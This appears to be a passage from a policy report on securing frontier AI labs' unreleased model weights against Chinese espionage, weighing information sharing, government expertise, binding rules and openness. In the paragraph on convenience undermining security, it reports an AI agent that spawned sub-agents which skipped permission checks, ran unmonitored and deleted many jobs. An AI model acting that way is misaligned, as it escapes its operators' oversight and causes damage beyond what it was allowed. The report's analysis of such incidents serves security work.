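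The advisory also explains why a lab has trouble catching this by itself. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the companies spread their requests across the labs' own services, cloud providers and resellers that automatically obscure who the user is, so no single company sees the whole operation. The agencies recommended, but did not require, that developers detect and block such requests, change how their models respond to them, and share intelligence with other organizations. Anthropic had publicly named three of the six companies seven months earlier, so the advisory was probably more useful to labs that had not yet done their own investigation.

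These measures protect models that labs already let the public use, but do little to stop someone from stealing the weights of an unreleased model. The main public commitment to preventing such theft is still the June offer to willing companies.

### How a requirement would differ

Suppose the NSA learns that Chinese hackers are exploiting a flaw in software that several labs use. Under either president's memorandum, it could warn the labs and offer help, and each lab would decide what to do. Under the kind of requirement Neuberger now favors, a lab would have to meet a minimum standard whether or not the NSA warned it. If the rule followed her reasoning about pipelines, the government would also learn how well each lab was protected. The NSA's warning would still be valuable, because a lab would struggle to meet a standard for defending against state attackers without knowing what those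 attackers were doing.

A requirement would also need a firmer legal basis, because a president can direct agencies by memorandum but generally needs authority from a law to impose new duties on private companies. If Congress wrote the duty into law, the next president could not cancel it alone, the way Trump canceled NSM-25.

The present arrangement may already be less voluntary than the memoranda suggest. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, reports that Axios described the NSA's oversight of unreleased models as "a secret regulatory regime". That description concerns the government's influence over the models and does not show that anyone requires the labs to guard their weights. A lab under that kind of pressure might even prefer a published security rule, because it could at least read what the government expected.

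## How far government should go in securing private labs

People who share Neuberger's worry about Chinese theft disagree about how much the government should do. Some would leave labs in charge and have the government share what it knows. Others want government experts to help defend the labs, and Neuberger is among those who want binding rules. Ben Horowitz, a founder of the firm where she now works, thinks labs can't keep their secrets anyway.

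### Four positions

Under the lightest approach, each lab runs its own security and the government mostly supplies information, as it does under both presidents' memoranda. Supporters say labs need no onerous rules because they already want to avoid a technical catastrophe or a Chinese victory, a view that Arnold (2025) describes but disputes in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*.

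The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article published before the July 2025 AI Action Plan, sets out a fuller version. Intelligence agencies would warn labs about hackers targeting their unreleased models, sometimes in classified briefings. Agencies would also publish voluntary guidelines, much as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention does for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The article argues that officials need this contact too, because without it Chinese hackers might know more about America's unreleased models than the American government does.

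Rosen wants the government more closely involved. According to Mehta, Rosen thinks labs would benefit from classified threat assessments and specialized cybersecurity expertise. Her view is hard to distinguish from that of The Cipher Brief article, which also proposes that a lead agency offer labs tailored security services.

The former officials who testified to the House Intelligence Committee on July 21, 2026 asked for more American counterintelligence, which would help the labs without requiring anything of them. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that China's spies would now be looking at "frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, Trump's national security adviser in his first term, said that the fight against terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking the people China tries to place in American firms. DiMolfetta notes that the White House has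 told agencies to help protect AI but has not given AI a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum research.

Neuberger has argued for requirements in a single sentence, but Arnold, a political scientist, has a detailed plan. He would leave low-risk models unregulated and require safety evaluations and some secrecy for medium-risk ones. For the riskiest, he wants government-audited data centers, security clearances for staff, and a classification system that treats the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. He rejects a compromise proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that would make labs disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold values disclosure but points out that it doesn't prevent espionage.

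*America's Endangered AI* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay copied on QOSHE, proposes milder rules. It recommends placing public officials in the major labs, sharing incident reports, and setting one binding set of minimum controls on weight storage, training systems and insiders' access. Its plan is closer than Arnold's to the pipeline rules Neuberger defended, because it sets a minimum without classifying a company's work.

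Horowitz (2026), in *Why Open Source AI Will Determine America's Future*, rejects the whole approach. Andreessen Horowitz posted the interview on April 13, 2026, with a summary describing keeping secrets as "always a delusion" because Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals. According to the summary, Chinese developers took over the open-source world while the Biden administration favored closed models, and the values built into the Chinese models spread with them. On this view, locking down a lab reduces its influence without keeping its work secret.

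### Whether a company can keep out a top state

Anthropic's admission that its safeguards do not cover the most capable state hackers supports the pessimists up to a point. In the same August 2026 risk report, the company said that it expects the job to get harder. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a cybersecurity blogger, lists its three reasons:

- Labs keep adding computing capacity at providers whose security varies.
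- AI is improving faster than defenses are, which helps attackers.
- Stealing weights becomes more attractive as labs close off the easier ways of extracting a model's abilities.

The company also named ten controls on its weights. For example, two people must approve access, and staff with powerful cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour. Another control limits how fast data can leave the network. If the limit were 10 megabits per second, a thief would need more than 18 days to copy a two-terabyte file, which would give the lab time to notice. But Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten controls, so outsiders can't tell which ones are weak.

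Labs are also borrowing methods from the intelligence world. Constantin reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, made a 24-year FBI veteran its head of corporate security, and put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. Anthropic has recruited intelligence officers to watch for risks among its staff. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic said it expects people to keep applying for jobs under false identities and warned that hostile states could pressure employees after they join.

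Two incidents in October 2026 show why the labs are worried. Authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The engineer pleaded not guilty. The security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said Cathedral had overstated the risk, as eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). There is no sign that either incident exposed model weights, but much of a lab's know-how is in conversations and messages, which controls on weights do not protect.

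That distinction also limits Horowitz's argument, because a lab can do much more to keep its weights than its ideas. Researchers can remember a training method when they change employers, but they can't memorize terabytes of numbers. Nationality is poor evidence of disloyalty in any case. Snowden was an American, and foreign services can bribe or threaten people from anywhere.

Nobody has shown that a company can defend itself indefinitely against one of the most capable states. The Cipher Brief cites experts who think this is impossible for any internet-connected system that relies on ordinary commercial products. But a defense that eventually fails can still be worth having. If Chinese models are about six months behind, as Neuberger believes, delaying a theft by six months preserves most of the lead the theft would have erased.

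### What isolation would cost

Rosen's proposals would slow research. Engineers on an isolated network can't simply download a tool or call an outside service. Tighter control of suppliers would delay new equipment, and limiting who can see a model would leave fewer people to spot its problems. The QOSHE essay calls even the rule that several people must approve access to weights "expensive to enforce and maintain". Neither Rosen nor the essay estimates how much time a lab would lose.

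An incident at Anthropic shows how convenience can undermine security. The blogger recounts that an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks and ran without monitoring. Anthropic found out only when one of them deleted many jobs. The company has since added controls that would probably have stopped this, but its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of its sensitive computers.

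As defenders of the light approach say, labs have good reasons of their own to prevent theft. But if only one lab isolates its systems, it may fall behind its competitors. The best economic argument for Neuberger's position is that a rule binding every American lab removes that disadvantage among them. Chinese labs, however, could still work at full speed. Whether the added security is worth the lost speed depends on how likely theft is, since a lab gains little by moving faster if China copies the result.

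There is a little evidence that labs can withstand some delay. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, remarks that OpenAI paused its training runs for two weeks and that America "did not lose to China". But that pause was short, and isolation would slow a lab for as long as it lasted.

The government could share the cost in several ways. The QOSHE essay proposes making strict access controls a condition of federal contracts and reducing the legal liability of companies that adopt them. Those incentives work only on labs that want them. Arnold proposes that the government invest alongside the labs. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also calls for public money and expertise to help labs protect the models they use internally against the kind of attackers SL4 is meant to stop.

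### Whether open models and distillation make secrecy pointless

Neuberger believes that the best closed models are still well ahead. The blogger who reviewed Anthropic's report disagrees and thinks that GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, is already as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation. If the blogger is right, the weights of Mythos 5 are not worth much to China.

That would not settle the matter for unreleased models, which outsiders can't query and so can't distill in the usual way. Mowshowitz worries most about the theft of a more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally. Stolen weights would also make distillation easier. The Cipher Brief points out that Chinese developers could use them to train smaller, cheaper models and so get around American limits on chip exports.

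Weights also contain abilities that a lab withholds from most customers. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards. Someone who distills Fable 5 can use only the answers its safeguards let through, while someone who steals the weights gets all the model's abilities.

Distillation is still a serious problem. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and the only case involving its Fable or Mythos models was illicit distillation. Anthropic now shortens or paraphrases some of the reasoning its models show users, so that models trained on it learn less. In Anthropic's own tests, this clearly reduced what those models gained in coding and hacking, though the company described the defenses as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

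By Anthropic's reasoning, these defenses could also push China toward theft, because weights are more valuable to an adversary that can't learn enough from a model's answers. Labs should therefore strengthen protections for answers and weights together. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told the July hearing that the United States should also exploit its advantage in chips. That advantage would help even after a theft, because a thief needs computing power to run stolen weights on a large scale.

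### The risk of secret gatekeeping

A government that helps labs keep secrets may also gain power over what they build. According to Constantin, Axios reported in December 2026 that the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. Axios also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models and had asked labs to pause work on breaking encryption, though it is unclear whether all the labs did. This account comes from one outlet's reporting about private talks.

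The government is also secretive about the reviews it acknowledges. It asks labs to submit their most powerful models 30 days before release, but the White House doesn't plan to publish how it evaluates them, Semafor reports. Semafor's columnist thinks officials have little to hide because they are still working out how to evaluate the models, and compares their position to aviation in the 1920s. Critics quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) suspect that the government may be deciding which companies get a head start. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI oversight, wants the work done in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned".

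Independent experts may not be much of a check. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI, notes that even outside evaluators of AI models have begun moving closer to national security agencies.

If the NSA both reviews models and helps guard them, a lab that depends on it for warnings about Chinese hackers will find it harder to object when the agency wants a model delayed. The lab may also hesitate to report a break-in. The QOSHE essay describes a partial remedy from Australia, where the intelligence agency that helps companies respond to cyberattacks has no legal enforcement powers, so companies can ask for help with less fear of punishment.

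This arrangement conflicts somewhat with Neuberger's wish for the government to see how secure companies are. One solution would be for the NSA to advise labs in confidence while a civilian regulator enforces a published standard. The regulator could keep its detailed findings secret because attackers could use them. A binding published standard might give officials less hidden discretion than they have today, because a lab could point to the text and show that it had complied.

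### A lab with a code-breaking model

Suppose a lab at SL3 has an unreleased model that can find weaknesses in widely used encryption. Something close to this has happened. Constantin reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that their AI was progressing unexpectedly fast on the relevant mathematics. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work.

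The lab has to protect both the model's weights and anything the model has already found. At SL3, it probably can't keep the weights from a determined Chinese operation. The findings are even harder to protect, because a mathematical weakness might fit on a few pages and several employees would understand it.

No one in this debate has set out a full plan for such a case, so the table below is inferred from their general views.

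| Approach | What the lab does | What the government does | Who pays | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | Tells the NSA and chooses its own defenses | Warns of Chinese operations and publishes guidance | The lab, except for the intelligence work | The warning describes an attack the lab can't stop |
| Expert help | Lets specialists in and restricts access on their advice | Gives classified assessments, tests defenses and looks for spies | Taxpayers for the specialists, the lab for its own changes | Specialists are scarce, and the lab comes to depend on the NSA |
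| Binding rules | Isolates the model, or stops using it until it meets the standard | Sets the standard, inspects the lab and penalizes failures | The lab, perhaps with public help | Useful research stops, or the lab complies only on paper |
| Openness | Publishes what it finds and keeps developing | Helps everyone replace weak encryption | Everyone who uses that encryption | Attackers exploit the weakness before others fix it |

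Information sharing alone is too weak here, because the lab already knows it is a target and still can't stop the attacker. Expert help could begin within days. Its particular danger is that the NSA is an eavesdropping agency and might prefer to keep a weakness secret and use it. The agency doesn't seem to have done that in December, when, according to Constantin, it warned the public sooner than even the companies had expected.

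A binding rule would come too late if Congress wrote it after the lab had built the model. Arnold himself says that secure data centers take years to build, while models improve within months. The lab could comply quickly only by shutting the model down or letting very few people use it. Either step could slow the lab's other research, because the same model may be doing much of it. Full classification, which Arnold proposes for the riskiest models, might also stop the lab from telling outside cryptographers what they need to repair.

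If the finding is likely to leak, the people who maintain the world's encryption should hear of it before the thieves do, which is a reason for openness. But publishing the whole method would help anyone who has stored other people's encrypted messages. Faisal reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting them, and new encryption can't protect messages that have already been copied. A public warning that leaves out the method avoids most of this danger. Eight large technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have urged organizations to switch to newer encryption as soon as possible.

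The best immediate response would therefore combine parts of several of these approaches. The lab would pause the encryption work, limit the finding to a handful of people and bring in government specialists, while the NSA warned the public to replace the vulnerable encryption. Neuberger's requirement would help most before the next such model, when a lab could still build the defenses first.
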